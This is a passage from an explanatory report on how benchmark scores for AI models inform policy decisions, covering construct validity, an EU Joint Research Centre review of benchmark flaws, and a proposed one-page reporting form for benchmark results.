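A policymaker may not need construct validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the guide, points out that olympiad scores could be a valid predictor of accuracy on textbook algebra even if nobody agrees on what "mathematical reasoning" is. The scores would only have to predict that accuracy well. Similarly, the benefits office could ignore the argument about whether GPQA measures reasoning and run several models on its 200 past cases to see whether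 the models with higher GPQA scores handle more cases correctly. If they don't, GPQA scores won't help the office choose a model for claims.

The guide omits a caveat that the researchers included in their paper. In the guide, they credit GPQA with showing that its results generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but in the paper they write that without comparisons to other multiple-choice science tests, its "generalizability remains unverified". The paper's wording is safer. The researchers also describe their ratings as subjective. They used only the evidence in GPQA's own paper, so later studies could strengthen or weaken any of the three verdicts.

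### What the Commission's researchers ask for

The EU AI Act gives benchmarks several roles besides classifying the most powerful models. For example, companies are expected to use them to show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure. For this reason, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications on what is wrong with benchmarks for *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the review gives their own views.

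One review of AI benchmarks describes nine groups of problems, from poor documentation to commercial incentives. In one example, a model that seemed good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays was detecting chest drains, the usual treatment, which many of the patients had already received. Its performance dropped by more than 20% when researchers removed those images. A hospital that relied on the original score might have bought a system that missed the patients who still needed treatment.

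The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a short summary of the review, lists conditions a benchmark should meet before anyone relies on it. It should have good documentation, clearly defined tasks and scoring, and protection against cheating and leaked questions. Its designers should account for different cultures, test real-world abilities, update it as models improve, and report errors and unintended effects as well as successes.

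These conditions are sensible, but few benchmarks would meet them all, and the list doesn't rank them. They also apply mainly to one benchmark at a time, so a curator could choose ten benchmarks that meet every condition and still have none that measures discrimination or office work.

The review's method is good for collecting criticisms, but it can't show how common the problems are, either. Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critical papers, followed their citations, and kept only publications mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks.

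### How officials use the figures

There is little direct evidence of how officials read benchmark scores. Stanford HAI's guide states that governments and others are already making high-stakes decisions based on questionable interpretations of benchmarks. Its examples are the EU AI Act and American officials' growing interest in evaluations. These examples show that benchmarks matter to policy, but they don't show that any official has misread one.

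Public documents provide limited evidence of how policymakers understand and use these results. British ministers signed a letter saying that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, but the letter doesn't show what they understood by the claim or whether it changed any decision. A department could also have drawn the right conclusion from a misleading figure because its own specialists had explained it.

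A government could test this cheaply by telling half of a group of officials that an agent "fails one task in three" and the other half that it "comes within six points of people", then asking whether they would let it work unsupervised. With 100 officials in each half, the test would probably detect a difference of 20 percentage points in the share who say yes. The same method could test whether a warning about coverage changes officials' answers.

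### A one-page reporting form

Until someone runs such tests, the safest approach is to list the main choices on one page, next to the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on a review of 52 studies of evaluation practice, identifies reporting as one of the field's weak areas. The form below has eight entries, and its last column shows the answers for the AI Index's main chart.

| Entry | What the analyst writes | The AI Index's main chart |
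|---|---|---|
| Question asked | The policymaker's question, in one sentence | How quickly are the best models reaching human-level scores? |
| Target domain | The tasks or abilities the answer should cover, with weights | Not defined, beyond tasks that "can be structurally evaluated" |
| Candidates considered | How many benchmarks, and where the analyst found them | Not stated |
| Selection rules | The reasons for keeping or rejecting a benchmark | Not stated |
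| Dates | When the analyst chose the set, and when the tests took place | Scores up to 2025; date of selection not stated |
| Coverage gaps | Parts of the target domain with few or no tests | No benchmark devoted to robotics, video, finance or law |
| Reliability | How often the model succeeds every time on repeated or varied tasks | Not shown; the chart gives the best score for each year |
| Conclusions the set cannot support | The mistakes a hurried reader is most likely to make | That one model has all these scores, or that a model at 100% can replace a person |

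An entry of "not stated" doesn't mean that the benchmarks were badly chosen. Stanford HAI may have had good reasons for its 11 benchmarks, and the AI Index has to serve many readers with different questions. But an adviser who sees "not stated" three times will know what to ask before using the chart in a decision about, say, staffing.

The selection and testing dates both matter because a benchmark set can become outdated between them. If a curator chose benchmarks in January because models failed them, and tested new models in November, a high score may mean that the models have improved or that the questions have leaked. A policymaker who knows only the November date wouldn't think to ask which explanation is right.

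The last entry is the most useful and the easiest to fill with vague warnings such as "Benchmarks have limitations", which give a minister nothing to act on. A minister can act on "These tests do not show whether the model can decide appeals" because it names a use of the model that the minister might otherwise approve.

The main result should go above the form, in a sentence or two that would still be accurate if someone copied them into another briefing. For the benefits office, they could read: "We tested the model on 200 of last year's cases, once each. We estimate that it would get 85% of a year's cases right, give or take 4 points, but only about 40% of appeals."
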